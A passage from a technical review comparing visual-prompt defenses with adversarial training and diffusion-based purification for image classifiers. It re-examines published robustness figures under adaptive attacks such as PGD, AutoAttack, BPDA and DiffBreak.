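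### Did C-AVP's attacks include the prompts?

Chen and colleagues don't make clear whether the attacker in their tests knew the prompts. The published numbers are more consistent with an oblivious attacker, one who did not know them, but they don't prove it.

Chen and colleagues may have used an attack that ignored the prompts. They reported 34.75 percent accuracy under PGD-10, close to the 32.26 percent that Xu and colleagues measured with the rule of trying every prompt, under an AutoAttack that appears to have ignored the prompts. An attack on the full system should probably have lowered accuracy well below that level. Ten steps of PGD make a weak attack, though, so the two figures could also be close by coincidence.

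Chen and colleagues' attack may also have been too weak in their comparison with three older defenses that do extra computation on each test picture. They report 50.6 percent robust accuracy under PGD-10 for one of these, which corrects the network's internal activations. According to Croce and colleagues, that defense's own designers had reported only 11 percent at 8/255, and about 50 percent at 2/255. Chen and colleagues don't state a perturbation budget for this comparison. If they used 8/255, as in the rest of their experiments, their attack on that defense was far too weak. Results for the other two defenses don't support this suspicion. For one, Chen and colleagues measured 0.4 percent, which is lower than the 3.7 percent Croce and colleagues obtained with an adaptive attack.

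Xu and colleagues' adaptive result of 0.01 percent does not settle the question either. C-AVP's clean accuracy in that test was 77.74 percent, about 20 points more than it had ever reached when trying every prompt, so they probably chose the prompts by predicted label. Under that rule, C-AVP's accuracy was already close to zero against attacks designed without C-AVP in mind. None of these published tests includes an adaptive attack on the version that Chen and colleagues designed, which tries all ten prompts. Such an attack would be straightforward, because the system's score for each class comes from one ordinary run of the network with one fixed prompt.

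### What happened to nine other test-time defenses

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine defenses that run an iterative computation on each test image, for example to clean it or to adjust the network. None of them uses learned prompts, but they are a useful precedent because most of their original evaluations relied on attacks that ignored the defense or approximated it badly.

Croce and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each defense, including the parameters of any auxiliary network, but not the state of the defense's random number generator. They combined Auto-PGD with BPDA and EoT where needed, transferred attacks from other models, and used RayS in one case. They ran most of these tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at an L∞ budget of 8/255, except where marked. The last column shows the underlying model's robust accuracy without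 the defense.

| What the defense does at test time | Originally reported | Re-measured | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential-equation layer | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Adds offsets to internal activations (2/255) | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Raises the loss summed over all labels | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Raises confidence in the predicted label | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
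| Makes predictions on altered copies agree | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Takes one step guided by a jointly trained network | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Lowers a detector's estimate that the picture was attacked | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Restores structure measured by a contrastive loss | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Adds noise, then denoises with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

Croce and colleagues got the 34.5 percent for the defense that adds offsets when they reproduced the original test. The defense's designers had claimed about 50 percent.

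All nine results fell, four of them by more than half. Four of the nine defenses made an already robust model weaker. The generative denoiser produced the largest real improvement, from zero to 33.7 percent, but adversarially trained models do considerably better without any test-time defense. Croce and colleagues conclude that none of the nine significantly improves on static defenses, which leave both the input and the weights unchanged at test time.

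The defense that adds offsets is the most similar to a prompt. It computes offsets for each picture and adds them to the network's activations, much as a prompt adds numbers to the pixels. Its designers argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to compute gradients through the whole process of finding the offsets. Croce and colleagues instead ran the defense to get its offsets, treated them as constants, and computed the gradient only through the final run of the network. This rough approximation reduced accuracy from 34.5 to 9.5 percent with 20 steps of PGD, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 5.6 percent.

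Like PAP, the defense that raises confidence in the predicted label changes each picture according to the undefended model's first prediction. It takes two steps that increase the model's confidence in that prediction, so it almost never changes the predicted label. These steps flatten the cross-entropy, which deprives PGD of useful gradients, and they also interfere with attacks that rely on scores. They don't affect RayS, which uses only the label. With 10,000 queries per picture, RayS reduced accuracy to 66.6 percent both with and without the defense.

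In the original evaluation of the defense that makes altered copies agree, a single-step attack often did more damage than a multi-step one, which was already a warning sign. The identity approximation alone was not the best way to attack this defense. The defense moves the picture through several intermediate versions, so Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over all of them to push every version toward a wrong label. After 1,000 iterations, accuracy was 3.7 percent. By comparison, Xu and colleagues' longest adaptive attack on PAP had 40 steps.

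An oblivious test can make a defense appear to raise robust accuracy when it actually lowers it, as happened with the detector-based defense. The underlying model had 49.3 percent robust accuracy. The defended system had 56.0 percent against attacks transferred from that model, but 43.8 percent against direct attacks. The frequency prompts on Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained model seem to follow the same pattern.

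Eskandar and colleagues found a similar problem with learned prompts inside transformers. Earlier defenses obfuscated gradients and failed against adaptive attacks when applied to prompt tuning.

In principle, a fixed set of visual prompts should be easier to attack than any of these nine defenses. All the optimization is finished before the picture arrives, so the defense only has to look up a prompt and add it to the picture. The attacker can reuse the shortcut that broke the offsets. The attacker runs the defense to select a prompt, holds that prompt constant while computing one gradient step, and repeats the selection before the next step. For PAP, this would require one extra run of the bare classifier per step, and the attack would use the prompts that PAP actually uses instead of the true class's prompts.

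## How do prompts compare with adversarial training?

Adversarial training protects a classifier much better than any published visual prompt. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models reach about 75 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with clean accuracy of 94 to 96 percent. PAP, the strongest prompt defense on a model without adversarial training, kept at most 17.64 percent accuracy against an attacker who knew its prompts. Adding prompts to an adversarially trained model appears to raise accuracy under attack by another five to seven points, but the attacks in those tests seem not to have accounted for the prompts. Prompts do have the advantage of leaving the classifier's weights unchanged, and some designs reduce clean accuracy very little.

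### Three ways to train against attacks

The standard method of Mądry and colleagues trains only on attacked images, minimizing the cross-entropy $L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), y)$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked version of the image $x$.

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains for accuracy on the clean picture and for consistency between the clean and attacked versions:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde{x})\big).$$

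The training attack searches for the change that most increases the second term, so it can move the prediction in any direction, whether or not the original was right.

MART comes from a 2020 paper titled *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. With $p_k$ for the probability of label $k$, its loss is

$$L_{\text{MART}} = -\log p_y(\tilde{x}) - \log\big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\tilde{x})\big) + \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big).$$

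The second term penalizes the most likely wrong label. The factor $1-p_y(x)$ gives consistency the most weight on images that the model misclassifies even without an attack.

The table compares the losses on three hypothetical images in a two-label classification problem. Each heading gives the probability the classifier assigns to the true label before and after the attack. Both β and λ are 5.

| Loss | 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.95 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.10 |
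|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.30 |
| TRADES | 0.54 | 2.10 | 1.97 |
| MART | 1.21 | 1.30 | 5.14 |

The standard loss is the same for the first two pictures because it does not depend on the clean prediction. TRADES gives the first a much lower loss, even though the model is less sure of the right answer there, so training with it can reduce clean accuracy in exchange for stability. MART gives the most weight to the third picture, which the model misclassifies even before it is perturbed.

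Xu and colleagues trained the same ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART. Compared with the standard method, TRADES gained 4.0 points of accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy, while MART gained 2.0 points and lost 3.9. In an early copy of the public leaderboard RobustBench, MART scored 56.29 percent and TRADES 53.08 percent, but that MART model used extra training data and a different network.

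### What changing the weights can do

Adversarial training changes the model's weights, so it can make the model less sensitive to perturbations around the original images, whereas a prompt leaves the model frozen and can only shift an image to a region of input space where the model happens to be less sensitive.

Suppose a classifier computes the score $x_1 + 5x_2$ and labels an example positive if the score is above zero. Typical positive examples are at (0.3, 0.05) and typical negative ones at (−0.3, −0.05). A typical positive example scores 0.55, but an attacker who can change $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 0.1 each can lower the score by 0.6, enough to flip the label. A prompt adds the same constant to every score, so raising it to protect positive examples would make negative ones easier to flip.

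Adversarial training can reduce the second weight to zero. The positive example then scores 0.3, and the attacker can lower that score by only 0.1, so it is still classified correctly. The same is true of negative examples. The second input was informative, but its signal of 0.05 was smaller than the attacker's budget, so the attacker could reverse it.

With the new weights, the classifier also gets an unusual positive example at (−0.05, 0.05) wrong without any attack, because its score falls from 0.2 to −0.05. Real models probably lose some clean accuracy in this way, because training discourages them from using fine details that help with some pictures.

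In a deep network, a small L∞ attack of size $\epsilon$ lowers the score $f_\theta(x)$ by roughly $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x f_\theta(x)\|_1$. Adversarial training adjusts the weights $\theta$, which changes this gradient across the whole input space.

### The best current results

The table gives the strongest published results. All the accuracies are percentages, and the sizes are approximate figures for each architecture.

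| Data and L∞ budget | Model | Weights | Extra training data | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 365 million | Generated images | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 300 million | Generated images | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-B/2 | 86 million | Generated images | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 197 million | Probably none | 78.80 | 62.12 |

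The first and last rows are the top RobustBench entries listed in *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 survey by Bunzel. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, and 29 of its 30 ImageNet models used no extra training data. The two vision transformers come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues. The larger one is about two percentage points more accurate on clean images than the leaderboard's first entry and almost as robust.

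*MeanSparse* (2024) describes a step that follows adversarial training. The step blocks small variations around a feature's average value before each activation function. If a feature averages 2.0 and the blocked range is 0.1 on either side, a value of 2.06 becomes 2.0, so a perturbation that moves the feature only within that range has no effect on later layers. Like a prompt, this step can be added to a trained model with little computation, but it removes information inside the network, which a pattern added to the image cannot do. The operator's gradient is zero in the blocked range, which can hinder gradient attacks, so a lead of 0.3 points over the transformer is weak evidence of greater robustness.

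Training on generated images makes the transformers much more accurate. Wu and colleagues varied the share of the smaller model's training images that came from a diffusion model. With only real images, the model reached 77.16 percent accuracy on clean images and 56.85 percent under 40-step PGD. With 90 percent generated images, it reached 94.40 and 73.77 percent. Both figures rose by about 17 points, which suggests that much of the apparent conflict between clean and robust accuracy was due to a shortage of data.

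They also varied the weight β in TRADES. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21 to 93.07 percent without improving robustness, which peaked at 71.31 percent with β = 3. A larger β normally improves robustness somewhat, so the best setting evidently depends on the network.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models as of February 2025. Seven of them were ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, smaller variants of these two large networks, or models built on their weights. The study's Swin-L was trained for 300 epochs with strong image augmentation.

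AutoAttack is a fairer test of adversarially trained models than of prompts because the trained weights are the whole defense, so an attack on the model tests all of it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also supports the AutoAttack figures. It tested top RobustBench models with BETA, a 30-step attack derived from a different formulation of the problem, and got almost the same accuracies.

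### Which comparisons are valid?

An attack may miss some adversarial examples, but every one it finds is real, so measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low. A larger perturbation budget also makes a test harder, because it allows every change that a smaller one does. Results from different tests can therefore be compared when the defense with the higher robust accuracy also faced the harder test. This is true of adversarial training in each comparison with a prompt defense below. The figures are again percentages.

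| Defense | Clean | Robust | Attack and L∞ budget | Did the attack cover the whole defense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 84.22 | 44.94 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Yes |
| PAP, ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 87.12 | 37.34 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Apparently not |
| PAP retrained, ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 90.44 | 17.64 | 40 gradient steps, probably 8/255 | The prompts but not their selection |
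| C-AVP, ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 57.57 | 34.75 | PGD-10, 8/255 | Unclear |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse, ImageNet | 78.80 | 62.12 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Yes |
| Frequency prompts, masked autoencoder, ImageNet | 82.7 | 15.9 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | Not the choice of prompt |

On CIFAR-10, even the standard method of adversarial training produces a more robust classifier than any prompt on the same small network, although PAP's clean accuracy is three to six points higher. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained Swin-L's robust accuracy is about 46 points higher than the prompted network's, even though it was tested at a perturbation budget of 4/255 rather than 1/255. At 1/255, its accuracy could only be higher. The two networks have different architectures, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

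Other comparisons would be misleading. In Xu and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner results, for example, PAP on the ordinary ResNet18 scores 80.27 percent and the adversarially trained model scores 0.84 percent, but only the second figure appears to come from an attack on the whole system.

Results under PGD and AutoAttack also aren't directly comparable. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31 percent accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43 percent under AutoAttack for the same training method, network and budget. A prompt with 50 percent accuracy under PGD could therefore be less robust than a model with 45 percent under AutoAttack.

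The perturbation budget matters even more. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network with standard adversarial training had 46.95 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 33.30 percent at 12/255 and 22.29 percent at 16/255. The frequency prompts' 69.3 percent under PGD at 1/255 is therefore a weaker result than 62.12 percent under AutoAttack at 4/255, although the number is larger. ADAPT's token prompts can't be placed in the table because their budget is unknown.

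### Prompts on top of adversarially trained models

A defender could also add prompts to an adversarially trained model. Xu and colleagues tested this with all three training methods. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in percent.

| Data and training method | No prompts | Frequency prompts | C-AVP | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 84.22 / 44.94 | 78.26 / 51.50 | 84.28 / 45.79 | 84.34 / 52.31 |
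| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.59 / 48.98 | 75.62 / 52.87 | 81.58 / 49.44 | 81.62 / 54.36 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.31 / 46.95 | 74.14 / 52.60 | 80.29 / 47.25 | 79.49 / 53.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, standard | 51.39 / 18.29 | 44.84 / 22.93 | 51.16 / 19.82 | 51.40 / 23.44 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, TRADES | 48.98 / 17.87 | 41.80 / 21.64 | 48.59 / 19.15 | 48.03 / 22.73 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MART | 44.29 / 19.18 | 37.76 / 22.80 | 43.86 / 20.66 | 43.71 / 23.74 |

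PAP raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.6 to 7.4 points and never lowers clean accuracy by a full point. Frequency prompts improve accuracy under AutoAttack nearly as much in some cases, but they lower clean accuracy by six to seven points. C-AVP has little effect.

These gains would be impressive if they held in the worst case. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists two newer training methods on CIFAR-10. One has 81.11 percent clean accuracy and 50.09 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other has 81.90 and 49.40 percent. Standard training with PAP appears to beat both methods on each measure.

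However, these are not worst-case gains, because the attacks apparently targeted the models without their prompts. An attack aimed at the prompted model could make it misclassify images that it had classified correctly under the first attack. When Xu and colleagues attacked through retrained prompts, PAP's gain fell to at most about two points.

The pattern of gains also suggests that the attacks are fragile. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack changes 39.28 percent of all pictures from correctly to incorrectly classified, and PAP's net gain of 7.37 points equals 19 percent of those. The same calculation gives between 15 and 21 percent in all six rows, across two datasets, two networks and three training methods. If an oblivious attack leaves a similar share of pictures close to the decision boundary each time, almost any mild distortion would restore the correct classification for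 a similar share.

Prompts trained for another network work about as well as a network's own. On Tiny-ImageNet, an adversarially trained WideResNet28-10 reached 23.71 percent accuracy under AutoAttack with prompts learned on a ResNet18, compared with 23.44 percent with its own prompts. On CIFAR-10, prompts learned on another network raised a similar network's accuracy from 49.45 to 54.99 percent. This suggests that the prompts do not work by correcting a particular model's weaknesses, which would presumably require learning them on that model.

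PAP's training losses offer a possible explanation. For robust models, Xu and colleagues raised the weight of the reconstruction loss from 400 to 5,000. This loss keeps the attacked image close to the original after the prompt is added. Removing this loss lowered average accuracy over three attacks from 59.57 to 54.19 percent, while removing the natural loss or the mismatch loss changed the average by no more than 0.2 points. Robust models also keep their amplitude prompts, which can weaken the frequencies that an attack tends to strengthen. PAP may therefore act partly as a mild filter on robust models, though Xu and colleagues don't test this.

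### Ordinary prompts on a robust model

Visual prompts were originally used to adapt a model to a new task. When the model is robust, prompts used this way keep some of its protection, but clean accuracy falls sharply. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that tested text and visual prompts on CLIP, measured this with ImageNet classifiers in *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting*. They froze each classifier, learned one prompt for each new dataset without using attacks, and matched every new label to an ImageNet label. In the version below, they revised the matching during training based on the frozen model's most frequent predictions.

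Prompts on ordinary models had no robustness. They had some on adversarially trained models, although Li and colleagues tested it only with FGSM, a weak single-step attack, and don't state the perturbation budget. They also report robustness as a share of the images the model classified correctly before the attack. The last column of the table shows robust accuracy in the usual sense, which is that share multiplied by clean accuracy. All figures are percentages for a ResNet50.

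| New task | Clean, ordinary model | Clean, robust model | Correct pictures that survive FGSM | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 26.23 | 17.70 | 34.36 | 6.1 |
| Traffic signs | 53.94 | 17.64 | 74.42 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.87 | 11.51 | 60.80 | 7.0 |

The 74.42 percent for traffic signs is less impressive than it looks because the model recognizes fewer than one sign in five. Clean accuracy here is only a third of what an ordinary model achieves with the same kind of prompt. None of the protection comes from training the prompt against attacks, so it must come from the frozen weights.

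Prompts trained on ordinary models look like noise, while those trained on robust models show recognizable shapes. Li and colleagues connect this difference to the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is used to train the prompts. In a robust model, that gradient tends to follow visible features of the objects.

Merging ImageNet labels into small groups before matching them to new classes recovers some clean accuracy. Each group keeps only its highest score, so a new class no longer depends on a single ImageNet label. On pictures of pets, this raised clean accuracy from 27.15 to 33.74 percent, while the share still classified correctly under the FGSM attack barely changed.

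Training the prompt against attacks had mixed effects. For flowers, it lowered clean accuracy from 17.70 to 16.16 percent and raised overall robust accuracy from about 6.1 to 8.6 percent. For pets, both clean and robust accuracy fell. The drop in clean accuracy was far smaller than with Chen and colleagues' universal prompt on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, but the gains were also small. Merging labels without attacks during training gave higher robust accuracy for pets and for a set of textures.

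### What adversarial training does worse

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy considerably. Bunzel compared RobustBench models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The CIFAR averages are approximate because about half of the matches use a related architecture, as no result exists for an ordinary model with the exact one. The ImageNet matches are all exact.

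The strongest models have narrowed but not closed the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best ordinary classifier of any architecture reaches 99.5 percent, and the leading MeanSparse model is 5.9 points lower. On ImageNet, the corresponding gap is 12.2 points.

Frequency prompts lose much less clean accuracy than adversarial training, under one point on ImageNet, but they also protect much less. PAP's advantage is smaller. The ordinary ResNet18 lost 7.7 points on CIFAR-10 with PAP, compared with 10.6 with standard adversarial training.

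Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each color value by at most eight levels, but an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 127 levels in a single value if the others stay fixed. Training only on the first kind of change leaves out the second. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points for ten models from RobustBench's L∞ leaderboard when several norms are considered.

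Prompts have not been shown to solve this problem. PAP also trains on L∞ attacks, and its high scores against the two L2 attacks appear to come from oblivious tests.

Finally, adversarial training requires permission and the means to change the model's weights. A company that licenses a fixed model, or has to certify every new version, may not be able to retrain it. For standard tasks, *RobustBench* offers more than 80 robust models for download, so users don't have to do the training themselves. But a downloaded model recognizes only the classes it was trained on, and adapting it with a prompt can have serious drawbacks, as the traffic-sign result suggests.

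Prompts leave the target model's weights unchanged, but the usual methods of training them still need access to those weights because the gradients pass through the model. A defender who can only submit images to a model and see its outputs would have to train the prompts on a substitute. PAP's prompts transfer between networks, but Xu and colleagues appear to have tested this with attacks that did not account for the prompts.

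## How do prompts compare with denoising the input?

Denoising protects a frozen classifier better than visual prompts do, but its measured lead has shrunk as attacks have improved. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) ran PGD through the denoiser DiffPure at an L∞ budget of 8/255. DiffPure kept 46.84 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while PAP kept at most 17.64 percent against an attacker who knew its prompts. Later attacks have lowered the accuracy of purifiers like DiffPure further. Denoising can also provide a mathematical guarantee, which none of the prompt defenses described so far has.

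### A new correction for each picture

Any denoiser $g$ adds some correction $c$ to the picture it receives:

$$g(x+\delta) = x+\delta + c(x+\delta), \qquad c(z) = g(z) - z.$$

A universal pixel prompt applies the same correction $c$ to every image, and the other prompt defenses choose $c$ from a stored set. A denoiser computes a new $c$ for each image, so $c$ can depend on the attacker's perturbation δ and cancel it.

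Suppose every pixel in a set of images is either 0.2 or 0.8. An attacker with a budget of 0.03 changes two pixels from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.23 and 0.77. A denoiser that moves each pixel to the nearer of those two original values undoes the attack. Adding a stored prompt of −0.03 and +0.03 would undo it too, but the attacker can reverse the signs of the perturbation. The pixels then arrive as 0.17 and 0.83, and the prompt turns them into 0.14 and 0.86, which doubles the perturbation.

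Real photographs contain every value in between, so a denoiser has to learn which pictures are plausible. PixelDefend (2018) was an early attempt that, according to *DiffAttack* (2023), purifies pictures with an autoregressive model, which estimates how likely each pixel value is given the pixels before it. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 95 percent on clean images but only 9 percent under an attack that approximated the purifier's gradients, with a perturbation size of 8/255.

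Even modern purifiers rarely restore the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to small input changes and finds that they more often smooth a perturbation into a consistent direction than reverse it.

### DiffPure step by step

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure. (This is not the Nie group that measured attacks on CLIP by frequency band.) DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The diffusion model is trained only on clean pictures, and the classifier behind it stays unchanged.

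1. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise $\eta$ to the incoming picture $x_a$. The amount depends on a chosen time $t^*$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise):

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta.$$

2. The diffusion model runs in reverse from $t^*$ to 0. At each small step, it estimates the direction in which the noisy picture becomes more probable, moves the picture that way, and adds a little fresh noise.
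3. The classifier labels the result.

On CIFAR-10, Nie, Guo and colleagues used $t^* = 0.1$. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. An attacker's change of 8/255 is about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise's standard deviation is roughly five times the largest perturbation. More noise would mask the perturbation more thoroughly but would also erase the image's content.

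Two theorems accompany the method, but neither guarantees that it works on a given picture. The first proves that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures move closer together as noise increases, but an attacker looks for individual pictures that remain harmful. The second bounds the distance between the purified picture and the original by the size of the perturbation plus terms that grow with $t^*$. This bound is smallest when DiffPure adds no noise, so it shows that too much noise is harmful but not that adding some helps.

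In the first measurements, a WideResNet-28-10 with DiffPure had 89.02 percent clean accuracy and 70.64 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained model of the same architecture, trained without extra data, had 65.24 percent under the same attack. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure had 67.79 percent clean accuracy and 40.93 percent under AutoAttack at 4/255.

Much of the CIFAR-10 result depended on randomness. When Nie, Guo and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with an equivalent deterministic one, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79 percent, but robust accuracy fell to 39.86 percent. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reaches the same conclusion by testing attacks on a deterministic version of the defense. It argues that randomness hides the effective attack directions, and that the purifier itself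 can do little to remove perturbations.

### How the measured robustness fell

An attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, and storing them all takes too much memory. Nie, Guo and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backward in time. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead used a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, which makes ordinary backpropagation possible.

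The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255. Lee and Kim's PGD ran for 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws.

| Source | Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie, Guo and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | Simple substitute | 81.45 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Adjoint | 74.38 |
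| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.60 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Surrogate | 46.84 |

Changing only the method of computing gradients lowered accuracy under PGD by 27.5 points. The adjoint method also inflated the measured accuracy of the differential-equation layer that Croce and colleagues re-tested. That layer's accuracy fell from 57.76 to 49.28 percent when they used direct backpropagation instead.

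AutoAttack is the weaker attack here, although it is the stronger one against fixed classifiers, so high accuracy under AutoAttack is poor evidence that a randomized purifier is robust. BPDA was the weakest attack of all. *Shared Vulnerabilities* explains that BPDA computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, which is nearly right for a blur or JPEG compression but not for a diffusion model, which substantially alters even clean images.

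Lee and Kim also contradict the claim that purification strengthens a robust model. An adversarially trained network had 69.03 percent accuracy under PGD on its own, 58.24 percent behind a purifier with 100 noising steps, and 52.97 percent with 200. In a later test at 8/255 with the full gradient, *ADBM* (2024) reports that increasing DiffPure's noising steps from 100 to 150 raised accuracy under attack from 42.16 to 49.02 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38 to 87.89 percent.

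All these tests purify the final attacked picture only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that this understates the danger when an attacker can resubmit a picture. Suppose the system mislabels an attacked picture in 30 percent of its random runs. A single test would usually count the picture as robust, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Visual prompts without random components don't have this problem, because the same picture always gets the same answer.

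Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, combined repeated purification with more accurate gradients. They found errors in every earlier implementation of full backpropagation through these purifiers. In one implementation, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. They also averaged gradients over up to 128 draws. With both changes, robust accuracy fell below 17.19 percent.

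Kassis and colleagues argue that an accurate attack can control what the purifier generates, so the perturbation doesn't need to survive purification. The diffusion model is also a neural network, and the right perturbation makes it generate features of the wrong class. Their proof describes the network's weights as depending on the image, which can be misleading because the weights stay fixed and only the network's behavior along the denoising path changes.

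They propose taking a majority vote over several purified copies. In the example with a 30 percent error rate, a vote over 11 copies would be wrong only about 8 percent of the time. Voting gave partial protection against attacks with a fixed budget. Kassis and colleagues then built an attack from low-frequency changes, which affect many neighboring pixels together and are harder for random noise to dilute. This attack reduced accuracy to about zero even with the vote. It limits how different the picture looks instead of using an L∞ budget, so the result can't be compared directly with the 46.84 percent.

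### The defenders' replies

Lee and Kim proposed a purifier that cleans the image eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and combines ten such runs. Under their PGD attack at 8/255, it reached 55.82 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, about nine points more than DiffPure. An adversarially trained model of the same architecture reached 66.01 percent, but under a shorter PGD attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, the purifier did better than adversarial training, reaching 42.15 percent with a ResNet-50, compared with 39.11 percent for the best adversarially trained model in the comparison.

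Other responses change the noise or the diffusion model. *Sample-specific Noise Injection for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (Sun et al., 2025) uses a pretrained network to estimate how far each image is from clean data and sets $t^*$ accordingly. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations so it learns to remove them and relies less on randomness.

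The highest recent figures come from Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*. Their method repeatedly adjusts the picture toward a target made from two or three denoised versions. A version denoised from heavy noise, $u_c$, keeps the broad structure and loses detail. A version denoised from light noise, $u_f$, keeps the detail and possibly part of the attack. With two versions, the target is

$$u = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c).$$

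If a pixel is 0.40 in the coarse version and 0.46 in the fine one, a γ of 1.5 gives a target of 0.49. This overshoots the fine version and restores detail that the coarse one lost. A variant adds a second model that has learned what typical perturbations look like.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with a WideResNet-28-10. The PGD rows use an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the AutoAttack rows apparently do too. The last row uses the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*.

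| Version | Attack | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two noise levels | PGD, 20 steps, one-step gradient approximation | 88.27 |
| Two noise levels | AutoAttack, gradient of the full process, 128 pictures | 71.09 |
| Two levels and perturbation model | PGD, 20 steps, one-step gradient approximation | 86.91 |
| Two levels and perturbation model | AutoAttack, gradient of the full process, 128 pictures | 87.50 |
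| Two levels and perturbation model | Low-frequency, 64 pictures | 90.10 |

If the 87.50 percent held up, it would be about 12 points better than the best adversarially trained model's 75.28 percent under AutoAttack. But the designers measured it themselves, on only 128 pictures, which leaves a margin of error of nearly six points either way. The simpler version lost 17 points when the attack followed the full process, so the one-step approximation had missed many adversarial examples. AutoAttack was also much weaker than PGD against DiffPure, so a long PGD attack with full gradients would be a better test.

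Wesego and Rooshenas address the risk of misleading gradients. They report that attacks which ignore the purifier's inner optimization can severely inflate measured robustness. When they removed an operation that blocks part of the gradient, accuracy with three noise levels fell only from 88.57 to 87.13 percent. In their own test with the low-frequency attack, a DiffPure-style purifier again scored zero.

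### Purifiers that separate amplitude and phase

Two purifiers from 2025 use the amplitude and phase spectra that PAP's prompts alter. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, found that attacks tend to damage both spectra more as the frequency rises. Their purifier therefore takes the broad structure from the incoming picture and leaves the fine detail to the diffusion model. After each reverse step, it combines the incoming picture's amplitudes $\xi_{\text{in}}$ and phases $\phi_{\text{in}}$ with those of the current estimate. With $H$ equal to 1 at low frequencies and 0 elsewhere,

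$$\xi = H\,\xi_{\text{in}} + (1-H)\,\xi_{\text{est}},$$

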